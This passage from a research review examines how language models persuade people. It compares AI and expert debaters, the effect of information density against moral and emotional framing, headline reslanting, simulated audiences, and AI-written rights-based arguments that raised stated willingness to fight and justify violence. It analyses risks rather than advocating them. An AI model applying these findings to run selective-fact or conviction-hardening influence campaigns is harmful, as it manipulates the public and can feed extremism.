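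False claims do not appear to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one large Llama model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. This is a fairly weak test, because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the rest of the data, too, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Models pushed to produce many facts seem to run out of accurate ones and then add inaccurate ones.

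The benefit of information may also depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same information instruction to seven newer models in two American experiments with 19,145 participants. They conclude that it made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT considerably less persuasive. In their first experiment, GPT-4.1 changed the stance of 17.1% of people, net of the control group, with a plain instruction and 12.7% with the information instruction. On average, the information instruction made no clear difference across the four models in that experiment.

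Chen and colleagues used only two issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants, while the British study used 707, so the disagreement may come as much from the issues as from the models. Either way, adding more facts does not always make a message more persuasive.

### Against people who persuade for a living

Chen and colleagues also compared the chatbots with real campaign advertising. A video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds raised support for the tuition policy by 13.5 percentage points, and conversations with the chatbots raised it by 20.3. This comparison is useful to a campaign deciding how to spend its money. It is less useful for judging who writes better, because a person who chats for seven exchanges and reads 600 words receives far more argument than one who watches a short film. In an earlier experiment of much the same design, with an older model, the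 difference between AI and human persuasion was too small to detect.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) removed that difference by having people and models hold the same kind of text conversation on ten British policy issues. The human side included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. All the models had the information instruction.

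| Persuader | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI, at human speed and length | about 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned to practise against the AI that had beaten them. They saw which of their conversations had worked, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. Their persuasive effect rose by about a point, which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

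The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers slowed it down and shortened its replies. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI's replies were held to roughly 55 words and 92 seconds each, the difference between it and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of 1.7 either way. The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

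The limits changed several things at once, so claims were not necessarily the cause. In a typical conversation, a person read about 1,900 words from the unrestricted AI and about 350 from the restricted one, and shorter replies contain less of everything. People's ratings of their partner give some evidence that claims mattered. With the restricted AI, ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points each, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6 or 7. Hackenburg and colleagues also compared claims and words directly, and found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

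For static propaganda, length matters but speed does not, since the reader sees the whole text at once. The AI outperformed skilled people only when it could show a lot of text to someone willing to read it, and the people in this contest were paid to take part. A social media post or a leaflet gives the writer perhaps 50 to 200 words. At that length, the model's advantage is that it can write ten thousand such posts. There is no good evidence that it persuades better than a capable person, which agrees with the earlier comparisons.

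Accuracy mattered little to readers. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many claims were false.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations of why messages with more claims persuade more, but cannot distinguish between them with their data. Each claim may add a little to the case. Readers may take a long list of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing each one. Or a longer list may be more likely to contain the argument that a particular reader responds to. If the third explanation is right, tailoring would help mainly where space is short. With more space, a sponsor who does not know whether a reader cares about children, foreign oil or household bills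 could put all three into one message, and each reader would pick out the part that suits them.

The effects shrank a great deal with time. When the researchers asked people again five to ten months after a single conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

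A final experiment measured behaviour, on which pre-AI framing studies had found almost no effect. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Four and a half months later, participants received another £1 to give or keep, and neither group gave detectably more than the control group. Giving a few pence on the spot is very different from voting, but the result shows that the effect is not confined to survey answers.

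### Whether facts matter more than frames

Supplying information ranked first of eight strategies and moral reframing seventh, and the AI beat the debaters by making more claims than they could type. These results suggest that information persuades more than framing does, but they don't rule out that framing also persuades. A model's ability to rewrite one argument in many frames may therefore still be a risk.

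The experiments do not support such a clear conclusion, partly because moral reframing was also the strategy with the fewest facts. In the third experiment, models appealing to moral values made about 2 claims per conversation, compared with 22 under the information instruction. At 0.3 points per claim, 20 fewer claims would lower the effect by about 6 points, which is more than the actual gap of 4.6 points between the two strategies. This estimate is rough, since the twentieth claim probably adds less than the second, but the shortage of facts could account for the entire gap. Moral reframing also did 1.8 points worse than the plain instruction, and there the shortage was only about 2 claims, which would account for just 0.7 points.

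A fair test would vary moral language and the number of facts separately, using four groups of readers to cover every combination. None of these studies did that. The closest evidence comes from the contest with experts, where people who relied mainly on stories, values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts. But they had chosen their own approach, so the better persuaders may have preferred one or the other.

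Nobody can supply facts without choosing them. A model given the information instruction and told to argue for a carbon tax might list ten facts about floods, crop failures and insurance premiums, or ten about oil imports and unfriendly suppliers. Both lists would count as information-dense, but they are also the household cost frame and the national strength frame from the running example, with numbers added. A list of facts that all support the same conclusion is a clear case of selection in Entman's sense. The *Science* study therefore compared two styles of argument, one heavy with evidence and one with moral language, rather than framed messages with unframed ones.

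The effects of facts and frames can also depend on each other. In the earlier example of Chong and Druckman's formula, the reader's ratings of 80 for children and 20 for the household budget gave an attitude of 50 at equal weights. A message that emphasizes the budget, shifting the weights to 0.4 for children and 0.6 for the budget, lowers the attitude to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44. Suppose the message also says that households get the revenue back, and the reader's budget rating rises to 60. The attitude becomes 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 60 = 68, slightly below the 70 that the fact alone would produce at equal weights. The emphasis therefore lowers the attitude by 6 points without the fact but only 2 points with it. Researchers would draw opposite conclusions about the cost frame depending on whether they tested only the emphasis or only the combination.

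The donation experiment supports the same conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues told Claude to explain what a single donation achieves, rather than to give as many facts about the charity as it could, because earlier research had found that dense information about an issue changes opinions but is less good at getting people to act. Their design took into account which facts the model chose and what those facts made the reader think about.

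The better-supported, narrower conclusion is that moral vocabulary with little evidence behind it is a weak way for these models to argue, and that a sponsor would do better to support a frame with facts than to rely on its language. Those facts can be accurate but selective. A message can give ten correct figures on flood damage and omit what the tax adds to the price of petrol, and a fact-checker who checked each claim would find nothing to correct.

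## What changes when the model changes the emotion or slant of a text

A sponsor can also keep the facts of a message and change its tone or political slant. The household cost message in the running example says floods and failed harvests "already cost families money". A model asked for an angrier version might write that they are "robbing families while politicians look away". That version is more emotional, but it also makes a new accusation, so testing it raises the same problem as testing emphasis frames that give readers different facts.

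*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* reports a 2025 experiment in which language models added emotion to fallacious arguments and were supposed to leave the reasoning from evidence to claim unchanged. GPT-4o mini was found to do this about 90% of the time. People were worse at spotting fallacies in the arguments with added emotion. This does not show that emotion makes a text more persuasive, because someone who misses a fallacy has not necessarily accepted the conclusion.

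### Hope, threat, sadness and anger

*Dissecting the persuasiveness of AI writing in climate change articles* reports a preregistered persuasion test in which 1,746 participants in the United States read static articles about climate change, each framed around hope, threat, sadness or anger. People wrote some of the articles, and GPT-4 wrote versions with the same titles and content. Thurgood, Balietti and colleagues describe what appears to be an earlier stage of the same project in *Inspiring climate action*. They took the human stories from the podcast Climate Connections and had GPT-4 match their length.

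GPT-4's articles were at least as persuasive as the human ones. The researchers found no evidence that the choice of emotion mattered, either across all the articles or among GPT-4's alone.

Articles that readers found more convincing and more novel tended to persuade more. The link with convincingness may do little to explain why, since readers who have just changed their minds will probably call the article convincing. The link with novelty fits the evidence that models persuade by supplying information, since readers can only learn from facts they did not already know.

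The experiment makes a large difference between emotions unlikely but does not rule out a small one. If each participant read about one emotion, there were at most about 440 readers per emotion. With a standard deviation of 25 points, as in the carbon tax example, the margin of error for comparing two emotions would be about 3 points. Static AI messages in earlier experiments moved people by about 2 to 7 points, so a 3-point advantage for anger over hope would matter to a sponsor.

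### Readers' feelings and their trust

Emotional rewriting changes how readers feel. In *Emotional Reframing of Economic News using a Large Language Model* (2024), 200 people each read three economic articles from the *Washington Post*. ChatGPT-4 had rewritten articles to express anger, fear or hope, and a human journalist had prepared neutral versions. The angry and fearful versions produced stronger negative feelings than the neutral ones, while the hopeful versions had little effect. Trust in the articles hardly varied.

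ChatGPT wrote the angry, fearful and hopeful articles but not the neutral ones, so differences in how readers felt could come from the author as well as the emotion. However, the hopeful articles had little effect on feelings, so authorship alone probably does not explain the result for anger and fear.

*When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) varied the tone and balance of one news article separately. The article was about local emergency managers who were no longer counting on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 rewrote it in a neutral or an extreme tone, and with one perspective or two. Two other models and three reviewers with expertise in political science checked the rewrites. Each rewrite then went to 45 people, and another 45 read the original.

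| Version | Anger (1–5) | Disgust (1–5) | Anxiety (1–5) | Perceived bias (1–7) | Trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.93 | 2.62 | 2.84 | 5.00 | 5.38 |
| Neutral, two-sided | 3.02 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 4.80 | 5.27 |
| Neutral, one-sided | 3.24 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 5.02 | 5.20 |
| Extreme, two-sided | 3.51 | 3.36 | 3.40 | 5.36 | 5.44 |
| Extreme, one-sided | 3.18 | 3.36 | 3.53 | 5.16 | 5.42 |

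Both extreme versions caused more disgust than the original, and the extreme one-sided version caused more anxiety. The differences in anger could be due to chance. Trust barely changed, and the two extreme versions scored slightly higher than the original.

The extreme two-sided article seemed the most biased to readers. Khatiwada and colleagues connect this to the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans to see balanced coverage as biased against their own side. Their evidence for this is weak, because the difference in perceived bias between this article and the neutral two-sided one narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. They also did not analyse Democrats and Republicans separately, which a test of the effect would require.

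The result for trust is also weak evidence. With only 45 readers per version, the margin of error for comparing two versions would be about 10 points on the carbon tax scale. Khatiwada and colleagues planned their sample to detect a medium effect, which is about twice the persuasive effect of a static message by GPT-4o, so they could easily have missed an effect of ordinary size.

Many participants may not have read closely. On average, they rated the arguments in the one-sided and two-sided articles as equally imbalanced (5.4 out of 7 for both), although expert reviewers found that the versions differed as intended. The researchers also discarded 115 of the 225 participants' written answers because they were copied, AI-generated, incoherent or off topic (some were hotel reviews), but kept those participants' ratings. Careless ratings make group averages more alike, so they can hide a real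 effect.

After the first round of ratings, the 180 people who had read a rewritten article were told that a language model had modified it, then read the original and rated again. According to the paper's abstract, this disclosure modestly improved trust, but the results show a fall of about 0.26 on the seven-point scale. Trust fell most for the extreme one-sided version, from 5.42 to 4.87, and rose slightly for the neutral two-sided one, although neither change was reliable on its own. Because people also read the original before rating again, and no group gave second ratings without a disclosure, the fall may have little to do with learning that AI was involved. Experiments that label a text from the start are a better test of the effect of disclosure.

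### Empathy without more support

Changing readers' feelings is useful to a sponsor only if opinions or actions follow. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026) tested for such effects in 1,654 American parents. All of them read about two versions of 2050, one with little climate action and one with strong climate policies. A control group read a factual report. A second group read the same content in letters that GPT-4 wrote as a person living in 2050. The third group entered their child's name, age, gender and location, and GPT-4 wrote the letters as that child, grown up.

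Parents who read the stranger's letters scored 0.63 units higher on empathy with people living in 2050 than parents who read the report, and those who read their child's letters scored 0.54 units higher. Support for a package of climate policies did not rise, with estimated effects on a seven-point scale of −0.01 for the stranger's letters and −0.05 for the child's. The child's letters had no detectable advantage over the stranger's.

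Parents who scored one unit higher on empathy scored about 0.52 higher on policy support. The stranger's letters raised empathy by 0.63, so if empathy caused that support, the letters should have raised support by about 0.33 (0.63 × 0.52). The margin of error rules out a rise of more than 0.18.

Perhaps parents who already care about the climate both feel more for future generations and support the policies. If so, making other parents feel more empathy would not change their views. The letters may also have offset any gain from empathy by making the better future seem less likely. Parents who read the stranger's letters rated that future 0.42 points less likely on a seven-point scale, and people who thought it less likely supported the policies less. But by the study's estimates, this would have lowered support by only about 0.1, a third of the missing support. Powdthavee and colleagues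 treat these analyses as exploratory because they did not randomly assign empathy or pessimism.

The control group read about the same two futures, so the experiment measured the effect of framing. The letters may have been persuasive, but no more so than a dry report. The analysis left out nearly a third of the otherwise eligible parents because they had not read both scenarios. The final groups had 659, 515 and 480 members, so if the groups started out about equal in size, more people failed to finish the letters than the report. Those who finished an emotional letter about the climate may already have cared more about the climate, which would make the letters look more effective than they were.

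Parents could also donate a $0.50 bonus to a reforestation charity. The share who donated was 3 percentage points higher after the stranger's letters and 4 points higher after the child's. Chance could explain both differences, but the margins of error also include increases of 9 or 10 points, which would be large enough to matter to a charity. The experiment gives fairly strong evidence that the letters did little to increase policy support, but it doesn't settle whether they increased donations.

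One smaller study did find an effect on people's intentions. In *The role of GPT as an adaptive technology in climate change journalism*, Jeng, Kasangu and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people climate news from the *Washington Post* in a neutral, fearful or fear-then-hope version. Half saw each article with a GPT-written summary and half with a standard 50-word preview. The fear-then-hope version raised intentions to act for the environment compared with the neutral one, but only when paired with the summary.

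Research on climate messages suggests why this combination might work. In *Hope mingled with fear*, Han, Xie and colleagues found in three experiments that people were more willing to act on climate change when they saw both a threat and an effective response to it. The threat influenced their intentions partly through fear, and the response did so partly through hope. The experiments did not compare AI and human writers.

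The result could also be due to chance. Two emotional versions in two formats give four chances to find a difference from the neutral text. If none of them had any effect, four independent comparisons would still have about a 19% chance (1 − 0.95⁴) of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. Small studies can produce false positives as well as miss real effects. Liu and Kai tested two ways of framing climate relations between China and the United States on 331 people. They found that the frames changed anxiety, anger, pride and excitement but made no significant difference to intentions to act online.

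Much larger samples are needed to separate effects on attitudes from effects on behaviour. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested ten established messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans, and six had statistically detectable effects. ScienceUpFirst, in a summary with the same title, reports that the messages could change beliefs but that the effect did not extend to donations.

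### Changing the slant

Rewriting a text's political slant affects trust more than rewriting its emotion seems to, provided the model changes more than individual words. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) used ten opinion headlines, each with a short description, from MSNBC, a liberal American news channel. They chose headlines that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy, such as "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate".

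In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini was limited to replacing emotionally charged words with milder ones, so "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". This had no detectable effect on 176 conservatives. Their trust rose by 0.05 on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.17. They also didn't see the article as less biased, and they were no more open to its perspective.

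In the second experiment, o3-mini could rephrase whole sentences to suit "a conservative communication style". The order on civil rights was now "viewed as permitting discrimination". Another 176 conservatives rated the new headlines 0.37 higher on trust than the originals, with a range from 0.26 to 0.48, and saw less bias in them. The 172 liberals also trusted the new headlines more, by 0.16. Across both groups, people also became slightly more open to considering the article's perspective.

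Feroz and Kunst conclude that framing matters more than vocabulary, but their rewrites also changed the content. Calling the order a licence to discriminate is an accusation, while writing that critics view it that way only reports one. When other conservatives compared the rewrites with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had changed 38% of the time for the reframed versions and 24% of the time for the word swaps. Some of the extra trust may have come from the weaker claims. The experiment also did not measure whether conservatives changed their minds about civil rights, and a reader can trust a headline more without agreeing with it.

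Bago, Muller and Bonnefon, in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, tracked readers from the headline to the article. Llama 3 rewrote climate headlines so they would not clash with the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change is not happening. For example, "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change. Studying birds could help" became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies". In a simulated social media feed with 2,000 Americans, the new headlines raised sceptics' upvote rate for climate stories by 11 percentage points.

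Headlines gained more upvotes when the rewrite made sceptics expect to agree with the article (a correlation of 0.70 across 28 headlines). Changes in the emotions they expected to feel were more weakly linked to upvotes, and that link could be due to chance. This again suggests that slant matters more than emotion, although removing any mention of climate change from a headline changes much more than its slant.

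Everyone then read one climate article in full. Their belief in climate change rose by 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100, depending on the question, with no detectable difference between those who had seen the original headlines and those who had seen the rewritten ones. The two groups also trusted the articles about equally. The rewritten headlines could bring sceptics to an article they might otherwise have avoided, but did not make the article more persuasive.

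Sceptics bookmarked climate stories 7 percentage points more often when the headlines were rewritten, but the difference was not statistically significant, and even this experiment was too small to detect it reliably. Bago and colleagues calculate that doing so would have taken about 1,000 sceptics and 350 headlines. They had 469 sceptics and 28 headlines, and the number of headlines was low partly because a professional fact-checker had rejected 19 of the rewrites as inaccurate or not relevant enough to the article.

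### Why simulated readers overstated the effects

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so a sponsor might prefer to test messages on a model that simulates the audience. Feroz and Kunst gave o3-mini each human participant's age, gender, race and survey scores and asked it to rate the same headlines as that person would. The table shows how much each kind of rewriting changed the ratings given by real and simulated conservatives.

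| Rating | Word swaps: people | Word swaps: simulated | Reframing: people | Reframing: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against conservatives | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.34 | −0.96 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.15 | +0.50 |

Word swaps had no effect distinguishable from zero on real people, but all their effects on simulated readers were distinguishable from zero. Five other models, including GPT-5, made the same mistake when simulating readers, so the cause was not simply that o3-mini approved of its own writing. Three of the six models also wrongly predicted that reframing would put liberals off.

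Feroz and Kunst suggest that the models judge bias by word choice, whereas people draw on their own knowledge and loyalties. In the first experiment, familiarity with the topic was the strongest predictor of real readers' trust but made almost no difference for simulated readers. The test format may also have contributed, because each simulated reader received all ten headlines in a single prompt, with original and softened wording close together. When 100 real conservatives saw both versions of each headline side by side, they rated the softened ones as slightly less biased, at 59.4 out of 100 compared with 63.1 for the originals. People who read only one version of each headline did not notice the difference.

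Simulated readers also agree with each other more than people do. For trust in the first experiment, their margin of error was less than half that of the same number of people, so the models' wrong answer looked more certain than the correct one. Adding more simulated readers would make the wrong answer look even more certain.

Models are worse at predicting which readers will respond. Feroz and Kunst cite a test by Cui, Li and Zhou in which models replayed 156 psychology experiments. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, usually exaggerating their size, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where an effect depends on some other factor, such as the kind of person. Tailoring relies on these interactions. In the reframing experiment, all six models predicted the largest gains in trust among people who identified most strongly with their political side. Among real readers,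 strength of identification made no detectable difference, and the gains were largest among people who distrusted the media.

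## What moral frames do to readers' convictions

Two people can both rate their support for a carbon tax at 80 out of 100 but hold that view in different ways. One thinks the tax is sensible and would accept a lower rate in exchange for more spending on railways. The other thinks it is wrong to pollute at children's expense and would see that exchange as a betrayal. Support ratings alone would therefore not show whether a message had moved someone from the first view to the second.

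Psychologists call this change moralisation, in which a person comes to base an attitude on right and wrong rather than on cost or convenience. At the extreme, the position becomes a sacred value, which the person treats as an absolute duty that may not be traded for other goods. A sacred value need not be religious. Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, note that some researchers measure it with a single question, asking whether a person would refuse to compromise on the position in exchange for material benefits.

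### From an argument to a duty

A reader who accepts the fairness message in the running example has a new reason to support the tax, one about wrongdoing. If it becomes the reader's only important reason, then in Chong and Druckman's weighted sum the weight on children approaches 1 and the weight on the household budget approaches 0. An opponent who offers cheaper electricity in return for dropping the tax is then offering something to which the reader gives almost no weight. The fear is that the reader will end up supporting extreme acts in defence of the position, because a duty that allows no exceptions can seem to justify almost anything.

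Martel and colleagues cite survey research in which people who called a value sacred, or non-negotiable, were more inclined to endorse dying for it, letting their families suffer or killing civilians. But this is a correlation, and people drawn to extreme positions may be quicker to call their values non-negotiable.

Other factors can also lead to the same result. In studies of gun and abortion rights with American and Spanish participants, Martel and colleagues linked endorsing self-sacrifice to moral conviction and to identity fusion, a feeling of oneness with a group or cause. Both links became stronger when the researchers threatened participants' views of themselves. *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession* (2026) describes an experiment in which Black Lives Matter supporters who adopted the role of a villain became more supportive of political violence, so a sense of duty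 is not always necessary.

### Moral and nonmoral frames written by people

Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, tested the first step in three experiments with 2,151, 1,590 and 1,015 American adults. They compared a control message with messages opposing crime-surveillance technologies and hiring algorithms on either moral or nonmoral grounds.

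Moral and nonmoral messages both persuaded people. The moral messages also made people see their attitudes more as a matter of right and wrong, while the nonmoral messages had the opposite effect. People who read the moral messages were less willing to compromise, and they compromised less on behavioural measures.

Two frames can therefore produce the same support and still have different consequences. The fairness and household cost messages might raise support for a carbon tax equally, but readers of the fairness message might be much less willing to accept a weaker tax. Most of the AI experiments described so far would not have detected this difference.

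Whether a sponsor wants that result depends on its aims. *Moral Gridlock?*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, points out that uncompromising conviction may suit groups that fight for a policy on moral grounds but can also stop legislators from acting at all. A foreign government that wants to paralyse a rival's politics might welcome gridlock whichever side its messages support.

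Exploratory analyses by Kodapanakkal and colleagues suggest that anger and disgust may drive moralisation, while seeing the technologies as expensive may reduce it. *Universes of Arguments* (Støstad, Lobeck and de Meulenaer, 2026) classified speeches in favour of redistribution in the US Congress and the Norwegian parliament from 2015 to 2022. Speeches about fairness expressed more anger and compassion than speeches about the damage inequality does to society. The study did not measure how listeners reacted, so it remains possible that anger makes readers less willing to compromise even where it persuades no better than hope, as in the test of GPT-4's climate articles.

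Surveillance technologies and hiring algorithms are also fairly new subjects, so few people are likely to have had settled views on them. A single text may have less effect on the moral basis of an opinion that someone has held for twenty years.

A moralised attitude can still change. *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* reports two studies of messages that argued against people's existing views. The more a person's attitude rested on moral concerns, the more persuasive a moral message was relative to a nonmoral one, though the nonmoral message was more persuasive when the attitude had little moral basis. A reader who sees a carbon tax as a duty may therefore refuse to trade it for cheaper electricity but listen to an argument that the tax is unfair to poor families.

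### AI-written arguments and support for violence

Hendricks and colleagues (2026) tested whether short moral arguments written by a language model can lead readers to support extreme acts. Their two studies included a total of 951 US Democrats and Republicans.

Hendricks and colleagues found a correlation between the concerns people connected with a political stance and how they held it. People who connected a stance with welfare, rights and fairness were more likely to see it as a sacred value, and these concerns helped to explain extremist attitudes in its defence. The researchers call these concerns universal because, unlike loyalty, they do not depend on membership of a particular group.

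Short AI-written arguments that appealed to individual rights and fairness made readers more willing to fight and die for a political stance and to justify violence in its defence. This was partly because readers came to see the stance as more of a sacred value, meaning one they treat as absolute.

Researchers estimate such a partial effect with the same kind of multiplication as for GPT-4's letters from the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument raises willingness to fight by 5 points and the sense that the stance is sacred by 4 points, and that each extra point of sacredness goes with 0.5 points more willingness. Then 4 × 0.5 = 2 of the 5 points would come from the increased sense of sacredness, and the other 3 from something else. The 0.5 is the weak part of the estimate, because an experimenter can randomly assign the argument but not the sense of sacredness. For the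 letters, this kind of calculation predicted a rise in support that did not appear.

The published version makes a narrower claim than the preprint, *LLMs Can Fuel Extremist Attitudes Using Universal Moral Framings*, which had 917 participants. The preprint reported that arguments appealing to universal moral concerns raised all three outcomes: the perception of an issue as an absolute obligation (its sacredness), the willingness to fight and die, and the justification of violence. According to the published abstract, only appeals to rights and fairness raised the last two, and the change in sacredness partly explains these effects. The abstract no longer lists welfare among the appeals that worked. The evidence therefore covers appeals to rights and fairness, not every moral argument a model might write, though it doesn't prove that appeals to welfare are harmless.

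The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size. The number of participants gives a rough lower limit. If about half of the 951 people were in the experiment and the researchers compared two equal groups, a difference would have to be at least about 0.18 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The measured effect was probably at least that large, unless each person rated several stances, which would make smaller effects detectable. The true effect could be smaller than the measured one, because experiments of this size tend to overstate the effects they detect.

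An argument about rights may lead to violence more easily than other arguments because it makes violence look like self-defence. In a study of 18,128 people in 58 countries, reported by *Church Times*, people in 56 of the countries endorsed violence to defend their group more widely than violence to advance it. Nicole Tausch, one of the researchers, warned that describing violence as defensive can make even highly questionable acts more acceptable. A claim such as "They are taking away your rights" presents violence as defensive, and it can be aimed at gun owners as easily as at supporters of abortion. Hendricks and colleagues do not say in their abstract whether their arguments worked in this way.

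### What stated willingness measures

People can say they would fight and die for a political stance without risking anything. An argument can also raise the average answer without making anyone dangerous, if it only moves people from strong to milder disagreement.

Answers to this question also depend on what people think others would say. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* describes an experiment with about 30 supporters of an associate of al-Qaeda. The supporters lowered their ratings of their own willingness to fight and die for both sacred and non-sacred values after learning that others in their community were less willing. If even committed supporters change their answers to match their peers, some of the participants who had just read a forceful argument may have given the answer that seemed expected.

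*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) studied conversations with models that argued from fixed moral rules or from consequences. It notes that a short-lived shift is hard to distinguish from people changing their answers while keeping their original attitudes. A follow-up survey would help to separate real change from this kind of compliance.

Research on less extreme behaviour, such as small acts of kindness, gives further reason to doubt that survey answers about dying for a cause predict who would actually do it. *The Behavioral Impact of Moral Appeals* (2026), a meta-analysis, describes the evidence that moral appeals change behaviour as mixed. In *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours*, appeals to care and fairness made some people more likely to say they would vote for a candidate who supported refugees, but no moral frame changed how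 people behaved towards refugees.

However, averages can also hide a danger, because political violence requires very few people. If a campaign reached 10 million readers and moved one in 100,000 of them to act, 100 people would act. An experiment with 951 participants would almost certainly include none of them, and its average would look the same with or without such an effect. The result from Hendricks and colleagues is therefore best read as evidence that AI-written arguments can harden what people say about a political stance, but it provides very little evidence, in either direction, about how many attacks a campaign would cause.

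### Are broad moral frames more dangerous?

A frame that appeals only to conservatives, or only to religious readers, has to reach those readers to work. If appeals to rights and fairness can strengthen the convictions of almost anyone, a sponsor does not need to know who is reading, and one generic message could replace many tailored ones. Suppose a group-specific message raises the sense of duty by 3 points among the 30% of readers it suits and has no effect on the rest, for an average of 0.9 points. A broad message that raises it by 1.5 points in everyone would have a larger average effect, although it would have half the effect on the readers the specific message suits.

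An early study with GPT-3 offers some evidence that certain moral frames appeal broadly. In *How convincing are AI-generated moral arguments for climate action?*, Nisbett and Spaiser (2023) asked 371 people in Britain to rate how convincing they found short moral statements, on a scale from 1 to 6. The statements used the five standard moral foundations (with care called "compassion") and a sixth, "good ancestors", meaning responsibility towards future generations. Half the participants read negative statements, which mostly described harm, and half read positive ones. Most categories had one statement by the researchers and two by GPT-3.

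| Moral concern | Negative statements, average rating | Best positive statement |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Fairness | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Purity | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Good ancestors | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Loyalty | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Authority | 4.5 | 4.5 |

People on the left found the statements more convincing overall, but statements about compassion, negative statements about fairness and positive ones about good ancestors ranked highest on both the left and the right. Purity statements, especially those with religious language, convinced religious people more than non-religious people.

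The "right-leaning" group included everyone at 5 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, so it contained people in the exact centre. GPT-3 also often failed to keep the moral foundations distinct. The best positive purity statement, for example, was about saving species from extinction, which has little to do with contamination or disgust.

GPT-3 wrote all the highest-rated statements, although Nisbett and Spaiser had picked them by hand from its output. People wrote the most novel statements, but readers tended to find novel statements less convincing. In the later test of GPT-4's climate articles, more novel texts were more persuasive. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. People can call a familiar statement such as "The Earth is our only home" convincing because they already agree with it. Nisbett and Spaiser did not measure whether anyone changed their mind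 or came to see climate action as a duty.

*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* describes an experiment that tested whether one-sentence arguments based on each of the five moral foundations changed people's opinions. The arguments moved both liberals and conservatives towards liberal positions, but only conservatives towards conservative ones. When the position was liberal, liberals responded to arguments from loyalty, authority and purity as well as care and fairness, so the position seems to have mattered more than the moral vocabulary.

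Broad frames may also spread further. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) reports that liberals were less willing to share a message on social media when it used conservative values to support a cause they agreed with. A reframed message might therefore persuade some conservatives but be shared by fewer liberals. Language models may tend to use broad frames even when nobody asks for them. When Shahid and colleagues had GPT-4 make comments more constructive, it replaced tradition and conformity with universal concerns.

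But people who share a moral vocabulary may not all accept the same message. *Similar moral values, different agendas* (2026) analysed 1,578,057 posts by members of Congress from 2019 to 2023. Democrats and Republicans used much the same kinds of moral language, but about different issues. *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* offers an explanation based on twelve studies. Both sides care about harm, but they disagree about who is especially vulnerable to it. Anyone who appeals to readers to protect the innocent from injustice has to specify who the innocent are, and may lose half the audience by doing so. A sponsor who wants to harden both sides' convictions could use the language of rights in every message, but would have to change the victim to suit each side.

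*Moral Framing in AI-Mediated Communication* (Sussman, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written and human-written Facebook advertisements aimed at Black Americans. The loyalty frame engaged this audience most, and the AI's advantage was clearest for that frame. Loyalty had been among the least convincing concerns in Nisbett and Spaiser's general sample, so a frame that does poorly with the general public can still do well with a particular group.

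However, engagement with an advertisement does not show that it persuaded anyone, and the engagement Facebook recorded did not match what people reported in the survey. Of the AI's advertisements, the loyalty ones were also the least similar in wording to their human counterparts, so what they said may have mattered as much as who wrote them. Facebook's system normally helps decide which users see an advertisement, which makes it harder to attribute a difference in clicks to the text.

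The claim that broad frames are more dangerous is therefore plausible but weakly supported. To test it directly, researchers could give people on both sides an argument about rights, an argument about loyalty to their own group, or a nonmoral argument with the same facts, and then measure several weeks later whether they would still accept a compromise.

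## Whether matching the frame to the reader adds anything

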